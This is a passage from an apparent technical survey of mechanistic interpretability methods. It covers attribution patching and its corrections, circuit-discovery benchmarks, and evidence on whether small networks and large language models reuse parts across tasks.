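If a unit outputs 9 for a singular subject and 11 for a plural one, and M is twice the unit's activation minus 20, then replacing 9 with 11 changes M from −2 to 2. The estimated change is (11 − 9) × 2 = 4, which is exact because M is a linear function of the activation.

Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives the gradients for all parts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections the same way, multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the gradient at the receiving part's input.

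The choice of contrasting input strongly affects the scores, because a part with the same activation on both inputs scores zero even if the output depends heavily on it. The neurons that Yavuz found for capital cities would score close to zero if the contrasting input were another question, because their activations hardly changed between questions.

### When the straight line is wrong

Suppose the output is min(a, 1), which rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Changing a from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change.

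Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the slope along the path from a to a′:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}} = (a' - a)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a+\frac{k}{m}(a'-a)}$$

The slope is 0 from 3 down to 1 and 1 from 1 down to 0. It averages 1/3 over the whole path, and −3 × 1/3 gives the correct answer of −1. With only five points (2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0), two of the slopes are 1, so the average is 2/5 and the estimate is −1.2.

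One common version moves a part's own activation along the path, as here. The other, which Li and Subramani used, moves the model's input and lets all the activations change together. This takes less compute because the same few runs can be used for every layer, but it no longer estimates the effect of replacing one part alone.

Relevance patching, the method of *RelP* (2025), keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each part's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so that none is lost between layers. In the example, the output is 1 and all of its relevance goes to a, which is 3, so the coefficient is 1/3 and the estimate is again −1. This is correct because the replacement value is 0. If a moved from 3 to 2 instead, the output would not change, but the estimate would be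 −1/3. Relevance patching needs only one backward pass. Li and Subramani found low agreement between the two corrections, so they are not interchangeable.

Kramár and colleagues found that when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its query or key have almost no effect, but a large change can redirect the head completely. The gradient is nearly flat in this region, so it can miss the effect of a large change. They fix this by recomputing the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the computation after it.

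Kramár and colleagues also found parts whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a part raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by a quarter, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 0.2. To reduce this error, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute scores, which requires one more backward pass per layer.

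### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, rather than to the part itself. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \delta^\top\nabla M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the part's activations. A multi-step version divides the path into segments and applies the correction to each. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

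| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |

The missing entry would have taken about 25 days on one GPU. No correction helps much on the factual prompts. This is surprising for integrated gradients, which become exact with enough points. An analyst therefore can't assume that ten points are enough. The one-step correction made the results worse for Pythia on names, where the replacement moved the activations too far. It also fails on the min(a, 1) example, because the second derivative at a = 3 is zero too.

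Errors of this size can change which parts end up in a circuit. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it only 27th. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

### Two redundant units

Attribution differs from the functional methods in a more basic way, even if its scores are perfect. It scores each part separately, and a cutoff then selects the set. A mask selects the whole set together, and clustering forms groups without needing a task.

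Suppose two hidden units, h1 and h2, are both 2 when a feature is present and both 0 when it is absent. The output is min(h1 + h2, 1), so either unit is enough. The methods give these answers for inputs with the feature:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 for each unit, so a cutoff keeps neither |
| Integrated gradients, moving one unit | 0 for each unit, so a cutoff keeps neither |
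| Integrated gradients, moving both with the input | −0.5 for each unit |
| Mask with a penalty on size | keeps one unit, and chance decides which |
| Clustering by activation covariance | puts both in one group |

The zeros in the first two rows are correct estimates, because removing either unit alone changes nothing. The mask selects a set that is sufficient but not necessary. Clustering groups the right pair, but it would have done so even if neither unit affected the output. As in the earlier example of redundancy, only the pair passes the necessity test.

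Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe the general problem. The effect of replacing two parts together is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction:

$$\Delta_{12} = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \text{interaction}$$

In the example, this is −1 = 0 + 0 − 1, so the interaction is the whole effect. Larger sets also have interactions among three or more parts. In GPT-2 Small, ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the preference for the correct name less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit. Adding up separate scores could not predict this result.

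It can also help to score in the opposite direction, by starting from the contrasting input and restoring one part at a time. With both units at 0, restoring either raises the output to 1, so both now appear important. But if the output required both units, restoring one would have no effect, and the original direction would work better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of heads from the two directions, using exact replacements. For subject-verb agreement, where the inputs differed in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the name task in GPT-2 Medium, where the inputs were less similar, it was as low as 0.15.

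*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests for backups more directly. The analyst removes a set of parts already known to matter, then looks for other parts that have become important.

### Masks and attribution scores on the same tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods. Its tasks are the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

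Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark keeps the best 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to half of them. All other connections carry activations from a contrasting input with, for example, different names. If m is the difference between the scores of the original and contrasting answers, the faithfulness of a circuit C in the network N is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

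where ∅ is the network with every connection replaced. If m is 4 in the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.5 with the circuit, f is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The benchmark's distance score is the area between f and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to implement a known circuit. For this model they report how often a connection inside the circuit outranks one outside it, where higher is better and guessing gives about 0.5.

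| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact replacement, one at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
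| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Choosing connections jointly with a mask gave no clear advantage over integrated gradients here. The mask did as well on the names task but worse on multiple choice, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. The benchmark may underrate masks, though, because it converts them into scores for individual connections and then keeps fixed numbers of the top-ranked ones.

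Exact replacement did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that effects measured separately may not predict their combined effect.

Combining the two approaches has since produced some of the best results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team used attribution scores as the starting values for a learned mask, then averaged the result with three kinds of attribution score. This hybrid had a distance of 0.04 on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.08 for integrated gradients over inputs. The two methods performed equally well on names.

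The hybrid did best on the benchmark's other measure, the area under f, scoring 2.43 on names in GPT-2 compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. But a value above 1 means the circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, probably because they leave out parts of the model that suppress that answer. The distance is therefore a better measure for describing what the model does.

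Masks had a much larger advantage in an earlier comparison. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) compares masks trained on the connections of GPT-2 Small with plain attribution patching and with ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that matter little. On the name task with 200 training examples, each method removed 96.6% of the connections. The divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's was 0.25 for the mask, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for attribution patching. The mask took 46 minutes, ACDC about five hours and attribution patching 21 seconds. With 100,000 examples, the mask was the most accurate and the fastest, taking 51 minutes compared with 3.4 hours for attribution patching.

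The mask had an advantage because Bhaskar and colleagues trained it to reduce the same divergence they used to compare the methods, although they measured it on new examples. The gap was small on two simpler tasks. The researchers also didn't test integrated gradients, which lowered the distance on names in Qwen-2.5 from 0.15 to 0.02 in the later benchmark.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared all these kinds of method with circuits of equal size. They ran each method 30 times per task with 100 prompts, then measured how often the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. (In the year task, they counted plausible answers instead.) The averages, in percent, were:

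| Task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | ACDC | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Choosing a later year | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Completing code documentation | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Predicting a letter of an acronym | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

No method is best in every case. The masks did poorly on acronyms, possibly because they were trained for at most 300 updates. In ten small models with known circuits, integrated gradients scored at least 99.7%, while masks scored between 93.9% and almost 100%.

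Geng and colleagues also question the divergence score typically used to rank circuits in such comparisons. When they compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less often in 13% to 24% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still change more of its top answers. *CircuitKIT* (2026) adds that the choice of replacement activations can reverse the ranking of methods, so a narrow lead on a benchmark is weak evidence that one method is better. The comparisons also test only sufficiency, not necessity or exclusivity.

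### Grouping attributions into modules

Attribution scores can also be clustered to find modules. In *Checking Functional Modularity in DNN by Biclustering Task-Specific Hidden Neurons*, Lu and Ester (2019) used them to divide a hidden layer into modules without naming any functions. They computed how much each neuron contributed to the prediction for each input, which gives a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. They then used biclustering to look for blocks of high scores, where the same neurons matter for the same inputs. In a summary of the project, Lu (2019) explains that the scores can come from several attribution methods, including one based on integrated gradients.

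Yu and colleagues, whose method groups neurons and prompts together, used activations in the table. If the table contained attributions instead, the method would group neurons by their effect on the output. The two curve-detecting units described earlier have similar activations, so a table of activations would group them. However, one raises the score for "8" and the other lowers the score for "1". If the attributions measure effects on the score for "8", only the first unit has an effect, so the two fall into different modules. If they measure effects on the score for "8" minus the score for "1", both units raise the difference and are grouped together again. The modules therefore depend on the output measure, although the clustering needs no labels.

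Lu and Ester found that only a few neurons mattered for any group of inputs, and that the inputs in a group shared clear visual patterns. Ablation showed that the modules were important for telling inputs apart, which by itself is evidence of necessity but not of exclusivity. The method also has the weaknesses of the attribution scores it uses. If those scores are plain gradients, the two redundant units above would have rows of zeros on inputs with the feature, so no module would include them.

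### When the cheap score is enough

Attribution patching is good enough for a first screening, particularly when the two inputs differ by a single word and the analyst will test the top-ranked parts directly. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it this way, testing parts in order from the highest score. They then replace random subsets of the remaining parts to estimate what the ranking missed. If the effect is small, it is unlikely that many important parts remain, although this check could still miss redundant parts that fall in different subsets.

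Zhang and Wang flag unreliable scores by dividing the size of the second-order correction by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every part with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Flagging is still worthwhile because corrections take a lot of computation. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the parts with a ratio above 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every part, with 28% of the computation.

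An analyst can also use a few exact measurements to correct the remaining scores, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) do in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign, so they measure a sample of neurons exactly and shift all the unmeasured scores by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to test the highest-scoring neurons. When analyzing many prompts, they correct each part's scores by its typical error, which they learn from a few of the prompts. On factual prompts, where the other corrections did little, this reduced the error of the average scores by at least 75%. They estimate that within a few thousand prompts, this method saves as much time as its exact measurements take.

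Direct ablation is necessary for any claim about a particular part, including the claim that it doesn't matter, because an attribution score near zero can come from a flat region, opposing effects that cancel, or a backup. A claim about a set of parts requires ablating them together, because their individual effects, whether estimated or exact, don't add up reliably.

A learned mask is worth training when the aim is to find a small set of parts that work together, when there are many examples, or when the parts are single weights that functions share in complicated ways. Starting the mask from attribution scores is a sensible default. If several parts are redundant copies, a single mask may keep only one of them. Retraining the mask from different starting values, or with a penalty for reusing the parts it kept the first time, can reveal the others.

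## Whether small networks reuse parts across tasks

Researchers who design a small network's tasks know which computations the tasks share, and so where the network could reuse a part. Csordás and colleagues tested networks on such tasks and concluded in 2020 that typical networks tend to specialize their parts but not to reuse them. Later studies have found clear cases of reuse in other small networks.

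### Addition and multiplication

In the first experiment, one network learned both addition and multiplication. It received two two-digit numbers and a signal indicating which operation to use, and had to give the last two digits of the result. For 47 and 85, the correct answers are 32 (from 132) and 95 (from 3,995). Both operations used the same input and output units, which should encourage the network to share parts between them.

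Csordás and colleagues trained a mask for each operation in a feedforward network and in an LSTM. In both, the operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The table shows the accuracy after they removed the weights that each mask had kept:

| Weights removed | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
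|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| those for addition | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| those for multiplication | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

The feedforward network could still do most multiplications without the addition weights, but it could do neither operation well without the larger set of multiplication weights. The LSTM lost both operations whichever set was removed. Some of this damage comes from removing weights in the outer layers, which both operations need, so the table doesn't show how much the two operations share in the hidden layers.

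When the feedforward network had only its addition weights and received the signal to multiply, it usually added. The LSTM usually gave a number that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

### The same addition learned twice

The second experiment reversed the conditions by using one operation, addition, with separate input and output units for the two sums, a + b and c + d. The numbers came from the same range, so one adder could have computed both sums.

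The feedforward network received one pair at a time, while the LSTM received both pairs together for six steps, or each pair alone for three steps. After removing one pair's weights, Csordás and colleagues measured these accuracies, where guessing would give 1%:

| Network | Pair 1 weights removed: pair 1 | Pair 1 weights removed: pair 2 | Pair 2 weights removed: pair 1 | Pair 2 weights removed: pair 2 |
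|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | 2% | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | 4% | 96% | 99% | 3% |

Each network had learned addition twice. The LSTM result in the last row is the most surprising, because an LSTM applies the same recurrent weights at every step and could have used one adder for each pair in turn.

Some separation is unavoidable because each pair has its own input and output weights. The hidden layers were also largely separate, though less so than the first table suggests. In the test that kept the outer layers intact for both pairs, the feedforward network got 7% right on the pair without its hidden weights and 62% on the other. The LSTM that received both pairs together scored 16% and 97%. The separation was weakest in the LSTM that received one pair at a time. Without the second pair's hidden weights, it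 still got 42% right on that pair and 76% on the first.

So two different operations with the same inputs and outputs shared more weights than two identical operations with separate inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They didn't test addition and multiplication with separate inputs and outputs, which would have shown whether similarity makes a difference in that case.

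### Scrambled digits

They next tested reuse when a network learns one task after another. Each of the 11 tasks used the MNIST digits with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. A network that has learned one arrangement needs only a new first layer to undo the next one, and can reuse all its later layers.

The researchers trained the weights and a mask together on each task, then froze the weights in use and reset the rest. They reset the whole first layer each time so that earlier tasks could not block the weights needed for unscrambling. Full reuse would have meant 100% sharing in the later layers, but the networks shared less than 20% while they had spare capacity.

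Tasks shared more weights only once a layer was full, which happened first in the output layer. This layer has 640 weights (64 units connected to ten outputs), compared with 640,000 between the two largest hidden layers. The late sharing is weak evidence that the network reused weights because the tasks had a computation in common, since few unused weights were left by then.

The networks could share more weights when the starting masks favored reuse. In another version, each new mask started with a probability of about 0.88 of keeping a weight from the previous task and 0.27 of keeping an unused one, and the later layers then shared far more weights.

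### The routing explanation

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks rarely reuse parts because learning to route data to them is hard. An adder can correctly add two different pairs of numbers only if both pairs arrive in the same form. If the first layer passes on a and b unchanged but turns c and d into c and −d, the same adder will return c − d instead of c + d. In a standard network, the weights that carry data to a module also transform it, so the network has to learn matching transformations along every route.

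The control with copied input and output weights supports part of this explanation, since its hidden layers were almost completely shared. The architecture can therefore implement a shared adder, but ordinary training doesn't produce one.

The scrambled digits are harder to explain this way, because the routing only requires rearranging the old first layer's weights to match the new pixel order. The networks also shared more after a change to the masks' starting probabilities, although this did not simplify the routing. A lack of incentive may therefore matter as much as difficulty. Training did not reward the arithmetic networks for having one adder instead of two, and each input pair began with its own random input weights.

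Attention solves only part of the routing problem. It moves information between positions, so a transformer can use one multiplier for both a × b and c × d if it computes the two products at different positions in the same layer. But Csordás and colleagues point out that attention can't rearrange the numbers within the vectors it moves. If two variables occupy different parts of a vector, a module that reads the first part can't use the variable in the second. They see a similar problem in networks built from predefined modules that exchange a single vector, because each module has to read its input from the correct part of that vector.

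### New combinations of known rules

Reuse should also help with systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. In SCAN, a network that can translate "jump" and "walk twice" should also translate "jump twice" correctly. Earlier researchers had shown that standard networks often fail when such combinations are missing from their training data. A network that fails may have a general rule for "twice" but not apply it to "jump", or it may have no such rule.

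To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands. They then trained masks on restricted sets, such as one in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations. If the networks used a general rule, training on the other verbs should have led the mask to keep it. Instead, the masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask removed almost half the weights that produce the "jump" action. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations.

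This conclusion depends on what the penalty removes. The command "jump" requires only one action, so the mask could keep a shortcut from the word to that action and delete the usual route from "jump" to the general rules. A network with reusable rules would then fail in the same way. The masked networks also did better on the missing combinations than networks trained only on the restricted data, so some of their general ability survived. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick add that nobody had looked in these networks for a part that performs "repeat" in general.

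Csordás and colleagues found a similar result on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems written as text. They trained each transformer on one of five tasks, such as differentiating polynomials or sorting numbers, with problems of every difficulty. Masks trained only on easy problems lowered accuracy on hard ones, although the same rules apply to both. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, partly because the hard sets can include some easy problems.

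These results describe small networks from 2020 and don't show that neural networks in general can't combine rules. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), which shares two authors with the mask study, reports that changing basic settings, such as training time and how word positions are represented, greatly improved transformers' performance on SCAN, the Mathematics Dataset and similar tests. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a large language model reached at least 99% accuracy on every version of SCAN when it was given 14 examples and solved each command in smaller steps. Neither result shows whether the successful models reuse weights, since a model with duplicated parts can also give correct answers.

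### Image classes and faces

Csordás and colleagues found weights in their CIFAR-10 networks that mattered mainly for single classes, although image classifiers seem likely to share parts because edges and textures are useful for many classes. They left out one class at a time and identified the weights that a mask then dropped. Removing those weights lowered accuracy on the missing class by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network and by close to 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell little.

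Dropout made the small network more dependent on such weights. Without dropout, the drop in accuracy per class was roughly 30% to 40% smaller. Removing the weights specific to cats or dogs improved accuracy on the other class, so some of these weights had helped the network tell the two apart.

Networks can also develop separate parts for larger groups of images. In 2022, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues reported in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* that networks trained to recognize both faces and objects developed largely separate systems for the two. Networks trained on only one of the tasks did poorly on the other, so the features that work best for faces and objects seem to differ. Both kinds of image entered through the same input units, so networks don't always reuse parts across tasks that share inputs.

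### Looking for subroutines

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network that learns one complex task divides it into simpler ones, which they call subroutines. The full task combines two yes-or-no rules, such as "one shape is inside the other" and "the shapes touch". The network is given four images, three of which satisfy both rules, and has to pick the odd one out, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

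A network could solve this by recognizing the whole combination, without checking the rules separately. To test this, the researchers trained a mask to find the part of the network used for a single rule, such as "inside", using examples where only that rule mattered. They then compared test examples where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule with examples where it broke only the "touch" rule. If the network checks the rules separately, the part found for "inside" should do better on the first kind, and the network without that part should do better on the second.

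They repeated this for every pair of the rules "inside", "touch" and "number" (the image contains a given number of shapes). They used ResNet50 and a wider version of it. They also tried a vision transformer, but it never learned the tasks well enough for them to analyze it. For language, they trained BERT-Small, which has four layers, to find the ungrammatical sentence among four. The subroutines identified whether a subject and a verb, or a pronoun and the noun it refers to, were singular or plural. They trained three networks per task and three masks per subroutine.

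In all 16 combinations of model, task and subroutine, the part found by the mask did significantly better on its own subroutine. The removal test was stricter. It gave a significant difference in only eight combinations:

| Model | Pair of subroutines | Significant difference after removing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | inside, touch | neither |
| ResNet50 | inside, number | both |
| ResNet50 | touch, number | touch |
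| Wide ResNet50 | inside, touch | touch |
| Wide ResNet50 | inside, number | neither |
| Wide ResNet50 | touch, number | touch |
| BERT-Small | subject, verb | subject |
| BERT-Small | noun, pronoun | both |

When only one of two subroutines passes, the other may be more spread out. Lepori and colleagues think this happened with "touch" and "number" in ResNet50.

They also trained the same masks on networks with random weights. For ResNet50, the parts found in random networks were about as specialized for their own subroutine as those in trained networks, so this test is weak evidence of what training produced. The removal test distinguished trained from random networks better, with significant differences for three of the six ResNet50 combinations and all four in BERT-Small. Removing the parts from a random ResNet50 reduced accuracy on both rules to chance.

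Even this comparison favors the trained networks somewhat. For each one, the researchers tried up to 24 mask settings and kept the one that gave the clearest separation on validation examples after removal. They reused these settings for the random networks, but a fairer control would repeat the search on each random network.

In one ResNet50 with clear results for both "inside" and "number", repeated masks for "inside" had an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, while those for "number" had only 0.13 to 0.52. The IoU between the two subroutines was 0.12 or less in the convolutional layers but reached 0.32 in the last layer, so sharing was highest near the output, as in the arithmetic networks that added and multiplied. The exact IoUs between subroutines are less reliable because they include only weights that all three masks for a subroutine kept, and the masks for "number" disagreed considerably.

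Pretraining made the subroutines in BERT-Small more reliably separable but had no clear effect on ResNet50. The two kinds of pretraining weren't comparable, because the BERT-Small weights came from general language training, while ResNet50 had learned to match altered copies of images from the same experiments. So the vision result doesn't show what pretraining on a large and varied set of images would do.

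### Why separable subroutines don't contradict the duplicated adder

Finding separate parts for "inside" and "touch" is evidence of specialization, because they are different computations. The double-addition experiment tested whether a network uses the same part for one computation in two places. A network can therefore pass the test of Lepori and colleagues and still learn addition twice. Their results agree better with those from the networks that both added and multiplied, where the parts for different operations were also partly separate.

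Their networks apply the same rule to all four images by design, because the same weights process each image in turn. The network never has to learn to send four images to one detector. If each image had its own input units and weights, as each pair of numbers did in the double-addition experiment, the network might learn four detectors for "inside".

### Recurrent networks that reuse computations

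The clearest evidence of learned reuse comes from recurrent networks trained on many short cognitive tasks. In a typical task, the network receives a direction and must remember it, then respond in the same direction. An "anti" version requires a response in the opposite direction. An additional input, the rule input, indicates which task to perform.

Earlier researchers trained a network on 20 such tasks and found clusters of units whose removal impaired only tasks that share a computation. To explain this, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo examined how activity changes over time in networks trained on 15 tasks (*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, 2024).

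The researchers grouped units by task variance, which measures how much a unit's activation varies with the stimulus during a task. They calculated it separately for each phase of a task, such as seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding, then divided each unit's variances by its highest one. For example, if a unit's highest variance is 0.8, when the network remembers a direction, and its variance is 0.02 when the network responds immediately, the normalized values are 1 and 0.025. Units with similar normalized values form a cluster.

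The clusters matched computations that several tasks needed, such as remembering a direction. The same broad pattern appeared in networks with different settings and was weaker in untrained networks. When units could have only positive activations, the clusters were easy to find. With the tanh function, which also allows negative activations, similar groups of task phases existed but didn't match groups of individual units. This agrees with Saha and colleagues' earlier finding that a network can be modular without specialized units.

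Task variance only shows what drives a unit, so Driscoll and colleagues also tested what each cluster contributes by setting its output to zero. Removing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Removing another impaired anti tasks and had little effect on others. The boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary, and the researchers sometimes removed two neighboring clusters together.

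### Tracking a shared memory

Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points to show that tasks reuse a computation. Fixed points are patterns of activity that stay the same while the input is constant. For instance, a ring of fixed points can store a direction because each point represents a different one. The researchers call the activity around such a structure a dynamical motif if it performs a particular computation.

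Two tasks could each have their own ring, so the researchers gradually changed the rule input from one task to the other:

$$u(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,u_1 + \alpha\,u_2$$

Here u₁ and u₂ are the inputs for the two tasks, and α goes from 0 to 1 in small steps. If the ring moves smoothly without appearing, disappearing or changing its stability, they count it as the same ring. The remember-and-respond task and its anti version shared a ring by this criterion. Two categorization tasks shared a pair of fixed points that stored the category.

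Other tasks shared nothing that this method could detect. When the researchers moved from an anti task with a delayed response to a task that required an immediate response toward the stimulus, the relevant fixed point jumped. Although a smooth connection is good evidence of sharing, a jump doesn't rule out sharing, because another path between the inputs might be smooth.

Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs even in networks almost ten times as large and without noise, which should have been able to hold separate copies. Limited space alone therefore doesn't explain the sharing.

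### Learning a new task with old parts

They also tested whether a network could use existing motifs for a new task, which was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. After training the network on other tasks, they froze all its existing weights and trained only the weights connecting one new rule input to the recurrent units, one weight per unit.

Networks that had learned the 14 other tasks learned the fifteenth quickly. So did networks that had learned only two tasks, one requiring an opposite response and the other requiring a remembered direction. Networks not trained on opposite responses learned more slowly and less consistently, and those with no previous training learned very slowly or failed.

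Because the weights were frozen, the networks had to reuse what they had already learned, so success alone doesn't show that they would do so if the weights could change. The differences in speed are more informative because they show that suitable motifs made the new task easy. For tasks with unusual requirements, such as deciding whether two stimuli match, training only the rule input worked less well than training the whole network.

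*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* found a similar mix of shared and specialized units in networks trained on five choice tasks. Using the same kind of variance measure, it identified one cluster active in all five tasks and others whose activity varied mainly in one or two.

### What favors reuse

The tasks of Driscoll and colleagues share their output units and most of their input units, while the two additions share neither. This fits the view that common inputs and outputs encourage reuse. But two of the cognitive tasks store the direction they have to remember in a shared ring even though they receive it through different input units. Removing one cluster impaired the task that used the first set of inputs, and removing another impaired the task that used the second. The networks thus processed the two inputs separately before converting them to a common form.

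Networks can therefore learn to route different inputs to the same part, which contradicts the strongest version of the routing explanation. The routing may have been easier here because two numbers can represent a direction, whereas the arithmetic networks used 20 input units for each two-digit number. Using the same output format for both tasks may also have helped. In the double-addition experiment, neither the inputs nor the outputs favored representing the two pairs alike.

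Similarity between tasks seems to affect reuse most when the tasks share inputs or outputs. Networks used the same motifs for cognitive tasks that required similar computations, and often used separate motifs for those that didn't. Networks trained on both faces and objects developed separate systems for them despite common inputs. In the double-addition experiment, identical operations were not enough to produce reuse.

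Limited capacity can force networks to share weights, as it did with the scrambled digits, so it helps to repeat the test in a larger network. But the large recurrent networks shared motifs even without this constraint.

Previous training helped the recurrent networks learn new tasks when it had produced the right motifs. Pretraining made BERT-Small's subroutines easier to remove separately, but nobody tested whether the model reused them. With the scrambled digits, the network reused little of what it had learned, even though almost all of it was still useful.

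Another difference is that the mask experiments measure how many weights tasks share, while Driscoll and colleagues mainly compare patterns of activity. Training masks on their recurrent networks would show whether tasks that share a ring also depend on the same weights. Giving each task its own output units would then test how much of the reuse depends on a common output.

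## Whether large language models reuse parts across tasks

Researchers have found both extensive sharing and clear separation of parts across tasks in large language models, partly because they looked at parts of different sizes. Every task takes tokens as input and requires the model to predict the next token, so all tasks use the same input and output units. Small networks often shared more parts under these conditions, which suggests that language models might also reuse parts a great deal.

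### Attention heads shared by related tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) presents early evidence for reuse. It compares GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the name task described earlier and for a task in which the model reads a short list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The two circuits share about 78% of their attention heads.

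To test whether the shared heads do the same job in both tasks, the researchers used the name task to work out how to improve GPT-2 Medium's performance on the colour task. They adjusted four attention heads in the middle layers so that the colour circuit behaved more like the name circuit, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Later heads also responded as expected from their roles in the name task. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap alone, because the circuits would also share any heads that every task needs, and finding those heads wouldn't show how to fix a particular error.

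Both tasks require the model to pick one item from the text and copy it, so the result may not extend to less similar tasks. Li and Subramani also criticize studies of this kind for not checking whether unrelated tasks need the same parts.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, translated each head's output into the tokens it favours most and found heads whose top tokens describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some heads favour "cities" when a prompt asks for the capital of Japan, and others favour "opposite" when it asks for an antonym. Under the paper's lenient rule, a head counts as a "lexical task head" if at least one of its top ten tokens describes the task on at least 10% of the prompts.

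For each of 17 tasks, they looked for such heads using instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") and examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). On average, 73% of the heads were the same for both prompt styles, which is reuse within a single task. Similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual question, also shared many heads, but unrelated tasks often didn't.

A shared head can also favour different words in different tasks. One head in layer 16 favours "cities" when the model has to name a capital and "companies" when it has to name a manufacturer. To test what the heads contribute, Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average activations on full prompts and inserted scaled versions into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which don't include the question. The model then gave the right answer more often, whichever style of prompt the activations came from. Activations from a related task,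 such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect, even though the two tasks may share some of these heads. The toy network at the start similarly used the same hidden units for addition and subtraction.

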